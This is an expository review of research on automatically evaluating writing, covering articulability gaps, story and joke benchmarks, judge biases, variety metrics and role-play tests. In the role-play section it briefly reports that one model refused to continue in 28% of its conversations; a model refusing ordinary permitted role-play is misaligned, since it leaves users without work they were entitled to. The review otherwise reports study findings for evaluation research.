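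Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The verifiability gap is the improvement from adding written criteria to programs, and the articulability gap is the further improvement from using the full model. For upvotes on Reddit stories, programs alone score 0.609, programs with criteria score 0.665, and the full model scores 0.792. Programs and criteria together therefore achieve (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing. Each full-model score is the higher of the scores from two versions, one of which also reads the criteria scores, and this choice slightly enlarges the articulability gap.

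The size of the gap depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for criteria. They used several methods in which a language model proposed criteria after seeing examples, or after another program had found patterns in them. They then estimated what the search had missed using capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. If most of the animals in a new trap are already tagged, few remain uncaught. Similarly, if the latest proposals mostly repeat earlier ones, the search has probably found most of the criteria.

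Let $\mu$ be the share of the last round's proposals that are new, and $G$ the AUC gained from the search. The criteria already found account for a share $1-\mu$ of the proposals and added $G$. If the missing criteria are no more valuable relative to their share, they can add at most

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so the missing criteria could add about 0.009 to the criteria's score. That would raise it to 0.674, still far below the full model's 0.792.

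This bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 points and checking whether later rounds gained more than the bound allowed. The detailed results show that the bound held at only 18 of the 30 points, although a footnote in the paper says it held at all 30. Most failures came in the first two rounds, and from the third round on it held at 13 of 16 points. The bound is therefore more trustworthy for long searches, such as the seven-round search on story upvotes, than for short ones.

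### Results by field

The table gives one task from each field, using popular votes or similar measures where possible. The last column gives the share of the full model's predictive power that programs and criteria capture together, calculated as in the story example.

| Field | Outcome | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Votes on Stack Overflow answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
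| Mathematics | Votes on Mathematics Stack Exchange answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Law and policy | Whether an agency responded to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Academia | Number of citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Journalism | BBC most-read list | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Creative writing | Upvotes on Reddit stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
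| Humour | Upvotes on Reddit jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

Academic papers and creative writing have the largest gaps. The BBC gap might disappear with more searching, because the bound on missing criteria (0.065) is larger than the gap (0.045).

In mathematics, programs that checked correctness could hardly predict which answer the person asking would accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at most, even though proofs and formulas can be checked. People on these sites choose the answer they find most useful, and a correct answer may be badly explained or longer than they wanted.

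In creative writing, the gap depends on who makes the selection. There was no gap for Wigleaf's annual list of the best very short stories, which editors choose. But the best predictor reached only 0.605 on that task, so even the full model predicted weakly, which left little room for a gap. Across all fields, the criteria worked best for expert selections and worst for popular votes, and gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision. This pattern explains only about 15% of the differences between tasks.

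The paper's introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where criteria capture only 61% to 85%, but also calls humour highly articulable. The detailed results support calling it highly articulable. Across the five humour tasks with a usable full model, the criteria capture between 68% and 96%, with a median of 85%. Programs alone capture a median of only 30%. People can apparently explain much of what makes a joke work, for example that it sets up an expectation and then breaks it, but a program can't easily check whether a joke does this.

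### Stronger judges and better criteria

Spangher and colleagues measure the gap between what a trained model predicts and what a set of criteria predicts. They rule out, one at a time, explanations other than tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words, but they do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. Their data also can't separate an unstated standard that readers share from variation between individual readers.

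A weak judge might explain the gap, so the researchers scored the same criteria with several models. Stronger judges generally did better on story upvotes, where the combined score of programs and criteria ranged from 0.619 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.660 with Gemma 4 31B. On two question-and-answer tasks, combining the scores of seven judges added at most 0.005. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge helped most on conference decisions about papers, where it added about 0.05, but the criteria still trailed the full model by 0.08.

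These tests don't settle what the best current models could do, because all the judges had open weights, the largest had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers excluded models that reason before answering. No field expert wrote a rubric for the study. More criteria of the same kind would probably add little. Going from 8 to 144 criteria on story upvotes raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated limit of 0.668.

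Other experiments suggest that part of the gap comes from the rubric format. When the researchers asked the judge directly whether a paper would be highly cited, without giving it criteria, its answers had an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.724 for programs and criteria together. The judge may have memorized which papers became famous. For stories, asking directly did worse than using the criteria.

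In another experiment, a model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing its votes or the criteria. A predictor trained only on these descriptions scored 0.771, and one trained on the full stories scored 0.802. The descriptions therefore recovered about three-quarters of the full stories' advantage over the criteria. This means most of what the criteria missed could be described in a particular story, though nobody had stated it as a general rule. The predictor still had to learn from nearly 77,000 examples which kinds of story readers reward.

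Part of the full model's lead over the criteria in creative writing may be unrelated to the writing itself. A story's posting time and position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than any predictor based on the text. Among stories posted at similar points in their threads, the gap was about 30% smaller. After a stricter correction for such outside influences, the full model beat the criteria on only three of 13 tasks, one of which was story upvotes. Spangher and colleagues consider that correction too severe because it also removes real differences in quality that correlate with length or topic.

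### Choosing by stated criteria

The gap matters when people use a rubric to choose between texts. Spangher and colleagues used 523 groups of human-written stories, where the stories in each group shared a prompt. Readers had favoured the full model's top choice in 72.8% of groups, the criteria's top choice in 66.7%, and a random choice in 54.2%. When the two predictors chose different stories, readers had favoured only the full model's choice in 101 groups and only the criteria's choice in 69.

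Developers also train models to score well on rubrics (covered in a later section), and the paper warns that this could gradually remove qualities that the rubrics don't mention. To test this, the researchers pooled stories by several language models with the human stories for each prompt, and both predictors ranked the stories in every pool. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, while the full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22.

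On average, the full model's top choice ranked higher by the criteria than the criteria's top choice ranked by the full model. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full model lost on the criteria. A likely reason is that the full model can learn most of what the criteria measure from the texts, while the criteria leave out the rest of the preference. The difference was small, at 0.047 for stories and 0.051 for jokes on a ranking scale from 0 to 1, and there was no reliable difference for answers to mathematics questions.

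The researchers tested only ranking and did not train a model on either score, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effects of training on rubrics. It also doesn't show that the full model chose better stories. In the larger set of pools, where humans wrote a quarter of the stories, the criteria picked a human story as the best in 74% of pools, compared with 55% for the full model. Nobody rated the machine-written stories, so it is unclear which predictor's choices readers would have preferred.

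## Creative writing

A score for a story can measure at least five qualities. Craft is control of language and structure, such as clear sentences and a plot that builds. Originality is how far the story departs from what most writers would have done with the same idea. Emotional effect is what the story makes a reader feel. Coherence is how well later parts fit earlier ones, which gets harder to maintain as a text grows. Variety is how much the outputs in a set differ from each other, such as ten stories that one model writes from one prompt.

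Researchers have automated the evaluation of four of these qualities in some form. Model judges and trained reward models score craft, usually as part of an overall preference. Programs estimate originality from text statistics. To test coherence, researchers plant contradictions in a script and check whether a judge finds them. To measure variety, they compute how much a model's outputs differ in meaning. Researchers rarely test emotional effect separately and usually include it in a broader rating.

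### Text statistics

Tutone and colleagues found almost no correlation between text statistics and human ratings of stories, as mentioned in the first section. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in reply to prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100 from different prompts on the forum. Then 115 volunteers rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, such as surprise, elaboration (richness of detail) and overall creativity. The researchers computed seven statistics for each story, and three of them illustrate the approach.

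Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after reading the earlier ones. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10, as if the model had chosen each time among ten equally likely tokens. High perplexity might indicate surprising writing or muddled writing, since both are hard to predict. The volunteers gave slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity, with rank correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

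The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's wording is not already on the web. For each length $L$ from 5 to 12, a program finds the share of words that are not part of any run of $L$ or more words in a web collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. The index is the sum of the eight shares. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains one six-word phrase from the web and is otherwise new. The share is 0.4 for lengths 5 and 6 and 1 for the other six lengths, so the index is 6.8 out of 8. A worn-out plot in new wording would score near the maximum. The index correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity and at no more than 0.11 with any dimension.

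Embedding diversity measures how much a story's sentences differ in meaning rather than wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of sentences, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and subtracts the average from 1. A story that scores near 0 repeats itself, and one that scores near 1 jumps between unrelated subjects. The score also had a weak negative correlation with creativity. However, Tutone and colleagues expect good stories to score in the middle, and a rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall. It could be close to zero even if the middle stories were the best, so a fairer test would check whether ratings peak at an intermediate value.

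The strongest positive correlation for any statistic was 0.29, between elaboration and repetitive grammar. The correlations are weak partly because the ratings are noisy. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, and the researchers don't report how well the raters agreed. If one rater's reliability was 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.36 for the average rating, and even a perfect measure of quality would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with that average. Correcting for this would raise the Creativity Index's correlation from 0.07 to about 0.12, which is still too low to be useful.

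### A judge that gave full marks

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, rate every story on the same 11 dimensions. It scored each dimension in a separate request, so that a high mark for fluency wouldn't influence the mark for originality. The table gives average ratings for five of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Volunteers, human stories | Volunteers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
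|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The judge gave every model story a perfect score on six dimensions, including creativity and originality, so its scores did not distinguish the five models on those dimensions. The volunteers rated the two groups of stories much closer together. The only reliable differences were in authenticity and elaboration, where the model stories scored higher.

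The judge's scores for human stories varied a little more, so the researchers could compare its ranking with the volunteers'. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge and the volunteers disagreed about which of two human stories was more surprising about as often as they agreed. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores, while the volunteers' creativity ratings were closely related to surprise and novelty. The judge may have scored stories as more creative because they were more detailed.

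These results come from one judge, which was well behind the strongest models of 2026. Its instructions reserved a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality. Many competent stories can meet that standard, so a stricter scale might have spread the scores out. Judges also differ in strictness. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored one set of outputs 1.16 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 did, and another set 0.35 points lower. The judge's preference for machine text is unlikely to come from favoring its own style, though, since no Llama model wrote any of the stories.

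The volunteers are also an imperfect standard because they ranged from professors to people with no academic background, and lay readers often disagree with experts about AI prose. About 91% were native Italian speakers, and each story was available in English and in machine-translated Italian. Volunteers who chose Italian read a model's wording even when a person had written the story, which may have hidden differences in style.

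### LitBench

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of a judge that gives every story the same score. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories written for the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner, so it required no paid raters. It has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

Raw upvotes would have been a poor guide, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They required at least ten upvotes per story and dropped pairs with similar totals. The winner also had to be the later post, because early stories have more time to collect votes. In the remaining pairs, the winner was the longer story 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until it was longer about half the time. A reward model trained without this last step learned to prefer longer stories.

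Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten general-purpose judges, choosing the winner in 73% of test pairs, a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Small open models scored between 58% and 66%. The best reward model trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%, a kappa of 0.56, with only about 8 billion parameters. Training one kind of reward model to reason before answering lowered its accuracy to 72%.

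Fein and colleagues helped the general judges by trying six prompts with each family of models and keeping the most accurate one. In three of the six, the judge had to predict Reddit upvotes instead of assessing quality.

Upvotes measure what the forum's readers enjoyed. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losers were often dry or confusing, but grammatical mistakes didn't generally distinguish them from the winners. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and people also upvote for social reasons. A quiet, slow story may do badly on the forum but well in a literary magazine.

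A further experiment tested whether the reward model's learned preferences carry over to machine-written stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, they preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. A story ranked first out of 64 should be clearly better than the one ranked last, so a 16-point margin is small. The reward model had learned something about readers' preferences, but much less than its 78% score on Reddit stories implies.

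*EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from human critiques, tests them on all 2,480 LitBench pairs and shows each pair in both orders.

### Trained raters and newer judges

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced upvotes with trained raters. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of model-written texts, covering fiction, poetry, scripts, speeches, advertisements and product manuals. The researchers hired 11 people through a professional annotation service and gave them eight hours of training, including 50 practice examples and a check on how well they agreed. The raters scored each text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant publishable and original and 2 meant competent but predictable.

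A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of its three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The first condition is weak, because when three raters each pick a side, at least two always agree. The researchers also excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. That would be impossible if the two texts in every pair had similar lengths, so length may still have influenced some results.

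The 14 judges that Ying and colleagues tested were right 53.9% of the time on average. On English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and OpenAI's o3 only 48.1%. Results also differed widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts, but these figures match 20 correct out of 25 and 8 out of 23, so a few pairs could change them a lot. On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%. The judges may share preferences in scripts that differ from the raters', but they all judged the same few pairs, so the pattern could also come from the small sample.

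One reward model that reasons before it answers scored 81.8% on the English pairs, and the researchers take this as evidence that a judge of writing needs to reason first. But two other reward models that reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and reasoning lowered accuracy in LitBench. The first model's lead may come from something else, such as its training data.

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested newer models as judges on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, averaging about 58%, and giving the judges a rubric made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 got 53% without a rubric and 57% with one. With so few pairs, a score could be off by about six points, so the order of the judges is uncertain. The results still give little sign that newer general models had become good judges of writing by mid-2026.

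Some later models still favour machine prose, at least in academic writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol compared sections of research papers by experts with sections written by the same two models. They preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The study assumes that the expert's section is better, which may not always be true. After the researchers revised the judges' rubrics using a training set of good human sections, the judges scored human writing higher on new papers, so the bias depends partly on the instructions.

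One possible cause is that judges favour text they find easy to predict, and model text is usually predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this by following models through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed how much they preferred predictable stories as judges. However, when asked which of two stories was more creative, every post-trained judge failed a basic competence check that the same models had passed before post-training.

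### Coherence in longer scripts

Coherence is easier to check than originality because a coherence error occurs at a specific place in the text. In *DramaGrow*, Zhang and Su (2026) used four Chinese models to write 160 five-episode dramas. They altered some scripts so that a later episode contradicted an earlier one, or a character acted on a secret that nobody had told them. They left the rest of each script unchanged, so any new fault had to come from the alteration.

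GLM-5.2, the judge in the main tests, read 35 pairs of altered and intact scripts. When it read one script at a time, it found the fault and named the right episode in 55% to 61% of cases, depending on its instructions. When it saw both versions together, it did so in 82%. The lower figures are closer to ordinary use, because a writer with a single draft has no intact copy to compare it with.

Zhang and Su also tested general preferences between scripts by different models. Five raters, two of them with professional drama experience, compared 135 pairs of scenes, episodes or full series. At least four raters agreed on 114 pairs, and only these counted toward accuracy. The other 21 stayed in the benchmark as disagreements. When five raters split three to two, a panel of three drawn at random from them reverses the majority 30% of the time. Some of WritingPreferenceBench's labels, which come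 from panels of three, may therefore depend on who was on the panel.

On the 114 pairs, GLM-5.2 agreed with the panel 85.1% of the time when it compared two scripts directly, and between 54% and 56% when it scored each script separately. Much of that gap comes from how the benchmark treated close scores. If two scores differed by 0.25 or less, it recorded a tie, which counted as wrong because the panel had chosen a winner. Without this margin, two of the three scoring methods reached about 72%. A different scoring form, which took the judge through explicit steps, reached 78.9% with the margin in place. Direct comparison still did best, about six percentage points ahead of that form.

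The separate scores were unstable. Across three identical runs, they gave the same preference every time on only about 30% of pairs, against 70% for direct comparison. The 85.1% is lower than the agreement among raters, each of whom agreed with the majority of the other four on about 94% of the same pairs. The benchmark had already excluded disputed pairs. The scripts are fairly short, with a median of 36 to 57 lines per episode, so the results may not apply to a novel.

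*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success on 50 shorter stories. Its judge consists of three copies of GPT-4o that discuss each story before deciding whether it is coherent, realistic and complete. The judge matched the majority of three annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators matched it 75%, 75% and 87% of the time. The annotators' figures are inflated because each person's vote helped form the majority. Three people tossing coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time. The judge had no vote, so its 83% is better evidence that the majority verdicts are at least partly predictable.

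### Marketing ideas

Advertising ideas have to be new and also suit the brand. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 blind comparisons from 678 people working in advertising and marketing. They compared short insights, campaign ideas and deliberately "wild" ideas that 16 models wrote for 100 brands. The researchers work for Springboards.ai, a company in the same field. A Bradley-Terry fit ranked DeepSeek Chat first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last, but the best model would beat the worst only about 61% of the time.

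Bhat and colleagues then gave the same pairs to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with three different judging prompts. The rank correlation between a judge's ranking of the models and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. The judges often ranked OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals ranked it near the middle.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human ranking. Each model took part in only about 460 comparisons for each kind of idea, so its win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. Most win rates were between 45% and 55%, so chance alone could change much of the ranking, and even an excellent judge might have correlated only moderately with it. This noise is a weaker explanation for the judges' dependence on their prompts. GPT-4o's correlation for insights was 0.17 with one prompt and 0.52 with another.

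General creativity tests predicted the professionals' preferences even less well. The researchers gave the models tasks such as listing uses for a bicycle inner tube, and GPT-4o scored the answers for qualities such as originality. On three of the four kinds of task, the correlations with the professionals' ranking were between −0.10 and 0.33.

### Variety across outputs

All the scores so far apply to one text or one pair of texts, so they don't detect repetition across a model's outputs. Suppose a model writes nearly the same story ten times and a judge gives each copy 9 out of 10. Its average is 9, the same as for a model that writes ten different stories of equal quality. Pairwise comparison has the same problem because a judge sees only one story from each model at a time.

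To measure variety, a program has to look at a whole set of outputs. Bhat and colleagues had each model answer the same prompt ten times, turned the answers into embeddings, and averaged the distance between every pair:

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, and $N$ is the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If the distances between three answers are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.31, $D$ is 0.22, even though two of the answers are almost duplicates. Checking the smallest distances as well as the average helps to catch such pairs.

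Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied answers, while Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to give repetitive ones. Averaged over models, the distance between different models' answers ranged from about 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the brand, where 0 means identical. Different models' answers were more alike for ordinary campaign ideas than for "wild" ones. Each model's wild ideas also differed from its own ordinary ones, most for Gemini 2.5 Pro and least for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

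Varied writing is not necessarily good, since random nonsense would score very high on variety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most varied models, but the professionals ranked it near the bottom for campaign ideas. An evaluation therefore needs to score variety and quality separately.

Embedding distances can also be large for superficial reasons. Tan and colleagues use semantic entropy, which first groups outputs by meaning. A model writes ten possible next steps, and a program puts two in the same group if each one implies the other. With $P(C_i)$ as the share of probability in group $i$, the entropy is

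$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

The measure is 0 if all ten steps mean the same thing, 1.61 if they fall into five equally likely groups, and 2.30 if all ten are different and equally likely. On 50 practical problems, it agreed with people's judgements of which model had the broader range of ideas at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for embedding similarity and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on shared words.

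Semantic entropy may be less useful for stories. GPT-4o scored 2.17 on the story task and Qwen3 32B scored 2.19, both close to the maximum, so the measure has little room to separate them. Scores may be this high because two passages seldom imply each other if their details differ. Two scenes about a lonely lighthouse keeper, called Tom in one and Elias in the other, would count as different ideas, although a reader would notice the repetition. The measure also compares possible next passages within one story, not complete stories.

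Larger and newer models were not more varied in these tests. On the practical problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had an entropy of 2.13 and the 405-billion-parameter model had 2.08, though the larger model was much better at completing the task. Together with the finding that post-training makes stories more predictable, this suggests that developers can improve the quality of a model's typical answer without making its answers more varied. The models in both variety studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

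A variety score also needs a baseline, because embedding models seldom place even unrelated texts at a distance of 1. Ten stories by ten different people would be a natural choice, and r/WritingPrompts already has many prompts with several human replies. If a model's ten stories were much closer together than the ten human ones, a benchmark could count that against the model even when each story was good.

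## Role-play

In role-play, a model speaks as a character, such as Sherlock Holmes or an invented starship captain, and a person joins the scene by talking to it. Companies such as Character.ai offer this as entertainment. Good role-play needs much of what a good story needs, including a distinct voice and a plot that moves forward. But the user and the model take turns writing it, so a judge has to consider how well the model played its part as well as how good the text is.

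### The parts of a performance

CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, scores role-play on twelve qualities. Zhu and colleagues use 12 for single replies and another 11 for whole conversations. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Crab*, object that long lists overlap, and that a short exchange gives no evidence on many of the items. Most of the qualities on these lists fall under six headings:

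| Part | What a judge has to decide |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the character know what it should, and nothing it couldn't? |
| Voice | Do the words and tone sound like this character? |
| Personality | Does the character behave as this person would? |
| Emotion | Do the feelings fit the moment and change for a reason? |
| Consistency | Do facts, motives and relationships hold from turn to turn? |
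| Enjoyment | Does the other person like the scene and want to continue it? |

Suppose a user plays a young sailor in 1805 and asks the ship's surgeon whether the water is safe. The model, as the surgeon, replies, "Boil it first, lad, or the germs will have you in your hammock by Sunday." The gruff voice and the concern fit the scene, and the medical advice is correct. But a naval surgeon in 1805 would not have blamed germs, because doctors accepted that explanation only decades later. Blaming foul air would suit the character better, even though it is medically wrong.

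A judge that checks facts would therefore prefer the worse performance, while one that scores only style would miss the mistake. If the surgeon said ten turns earlier that the ship had run out of fuel, the reply is also inconsistent, though the user may still enjoy it. A judge that reads only the last exchange can't detect the inconsistency.

Real models also do well on some parts of role-play and badly on others. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Grok 4.3 scored 4.38 out of 5 for keeping its character stable over a conversation but 1.71 for moving the plot forward. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher on stability (4.41) and much higher on plot (3.81).

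### PingPong and its successors

Many role-play tests now use one model to play the character, another to play the user, and others to judge. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) describes an early version. The player model receives a description of a character, and an "interrogator" model receives a description of a situation and writes the user's messages. Neither sees the other's instructions, because real users seldom know everything about the character. Two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, score each of the player's turns from 1 to 5 for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. They must quote the conversation and explain their reasoning before giving a score.

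Eight characters and eight situations give 64 conversations per model, with 288 scored turns. Some situations imitate common user behaviour, and others try to break the character. The test costs less than $3 per model. In Gusev's first version, one model was both the interrogator, which plays the user, and the judge. Separating the roles saved money by letting a cheap model play the user, since the choice of interrogator affected the scores less than the choice of judge.

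To check the judges, five people rated 250 English and 265 Russian samples. The table gives the rank correlations between their average ratings and the automatic scores.

| Quality | English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | English, both judges | Russian, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character | 0.448 | 0.460 | 0.435 |
| Entertaining | 0.616 | 0.646 | 0.617 |
| Fluent | 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.529 |
| Overall | 0.554 | 0.604 | 0.612 |

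The judges predicted entertainment better than faithfulness to the character. Their low figure for English fluency may be a poor measure of the judges, because the ten highest-ranked models all averaged between 4.79 and 4.94, which left very little difference to rank, and the five raters were native speakers of Russian.

The final scores were also close. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 4.65 and GPT-4o came tenth with 4.50, each with a margin of error of at least 0.07. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first even though it refused to answer at some point in 28% of its conversations, which might annoy a user more than a slightly dull reply.

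Later versions change the interrogator or the judges. *DMT-RoleBench* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the interrogator a topic and a purpose, such as testing the limits of the character's knowledge, so that conversations stay similar enough to compare. In *PersonaArena* (2026), the tested model plays the protagonist, and Qwen3-32B controls all the other characters. Three models judge, and a fourth steps in when they disagree too much. One of the three is also Qwen3-32B, so it scores scenes it helped write.

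### Trained judges

Other researchers train a judge on human ratings of role-play. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) describes one such method, CharacterEval, in which a model receives a character's profile and a stored dialogue and writes the next line, which a reward model scores from 1 to 5.

He and colleagues trained a similar judge, RoleRM, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It scores six qualities from 0 to 3. The researchers began with a ten-point scale, but their annotators differed too much in how they used it. The annotators also struggled to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of the role, so the researchers merged the two. They dropped empathy because its scores varied widely and many dialogues hardly showed it. These changes made the ratings more reliable, but a score that leaves out empathy may be less valid for a companion character.

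RoleRM's scores were closer to the annotators' than ChatGPT's were on all six qualities. ChatGPT tended to score too high. For example, it gave the line "I have not yet made up my mind" full marks for voice, knowledge, emotion and engagement, though the line shows almost none of these. The size of RoleRM's advantage is unclear, because the paper's abstract calls it significant and a later section calls it insignificant. ChatGPT also wrote 30% of the data as deliberately poor examples, so RoleRM may have learned partly to recognise the kind of bad role-play that ChatGPT writes.

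The same team used RoleRM to refine its own role-playing models and then rank them against others. Its best model came first under RoleRM, but a different model came first under each of the four other automatic judges. Human annotators also ranked a Crab model against GPT-3.5 and Pygmalion-2-7B, an older role-play model. They put the Crab model first in about 48% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. It is probably better than those two, but RoleRM's ranking of stronger rivals is less convincing.

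### Hiding the character's name

Many benchmarks use famous characters that a model may have learned about in training. Peng and Chen tested how much this knowledge helps by replacing the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder. They put the name back into the replies before scoring so that the placeholder wouldn't influence the judge.

When the character's name was withheld, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average on CharacterEval's five scores for faithfulness to the character fell from 3.251 to 3.229 and GPT-4o's from 2.884 to 2.792, while Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 2.907 to 2.913. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. On RoleAgentBench, a model judge preferred replies written with the name more often than those written without it. Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from models' memory of the characters. Their figures show a benefit, but it was small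 on CharacterEval.

The experiment may also understate the benefit, because the researchers hid only the name of the character being played. A profile could still list Ron and Hermione as the character's friends, and most models would recognise Harry Potter from that. Invented characters are a stricter test, and 240 of the 300 characters in the pool built by Zhu and colleagues are original. Yuan and colleagues sometimes give the model only a name, to test what it remembers.

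The wording of the prompt can matter more than the character's name. In further tests without names, Peng and Chen added a four-letter personality type to the prompt, which the model had worked out by answering a questionnaire in character. GPT-4o's faithfulness score rose from 2.801 to 2.975, a bigger change than hiding the names had made. Llama's fell slightly, from 2.898 to 2.887.

### Knowledge errors and emotion

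RoleKE-Bench tests whether models notice mistakes about a character's knowledge. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*. A known-knowledge error concerns something the character knows, such as the surgeon misremembering the name of his ship. An unknown-knowledge error concerns something the character could not know, such as the surgeon knowing about germs. Even the newest models in the study were poor at detecting both, especially known-knowledge errors. A judge model with the same weakness would miss these errors when evaluating another model's role-play.

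*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) divides the use of a character's knowledge into four abilities: anchoring, selecting, bounding and enacting. The surgeon's reply fails at bounding because the model used knowledge that the character lacks. Testing the abilities separately helps a developer see what to fix. The study also found that improving a model's use of memory improved its replies.

Tests of emotional fidelity check whether a character's feelings change during a conversation as the original character's would. A proud character and a timid one should react differently to the same insult, so a judge can't simply reward warmth. Emotional fidelity seems to be one of the hardest parts of role-play for models. When He and colleagues compared 14 models on RoleRM's scale of 0 to 3, the top score was 1.77 for emotional expression and 2.87 for fluency. Emotional fidelity may also be hard to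 judge, since the annotators' empathy scores varied widely.

### Can judges tell who is speaking?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a model can't judge how well someone plays a character if it can't tell which character is speaking. Each of their 28,565 items is an exchange from a novel, a Chinese screenplay or a video in which an expert explains a subject to people with different levels of knowledge. The model is told who speaks first and must identify the second speaker from four or five candidates with written profiles. In the items from novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles are most similar to the second speaker's.

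Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 68.8%, and most models scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty university students averaged 90.8%. In one item, Harry Potter wonders in a private thought why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A reader can tell that the reply is Ron's. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability of being the speaker and Ron 10%, on the grounds that the tone was too measured for Ron.

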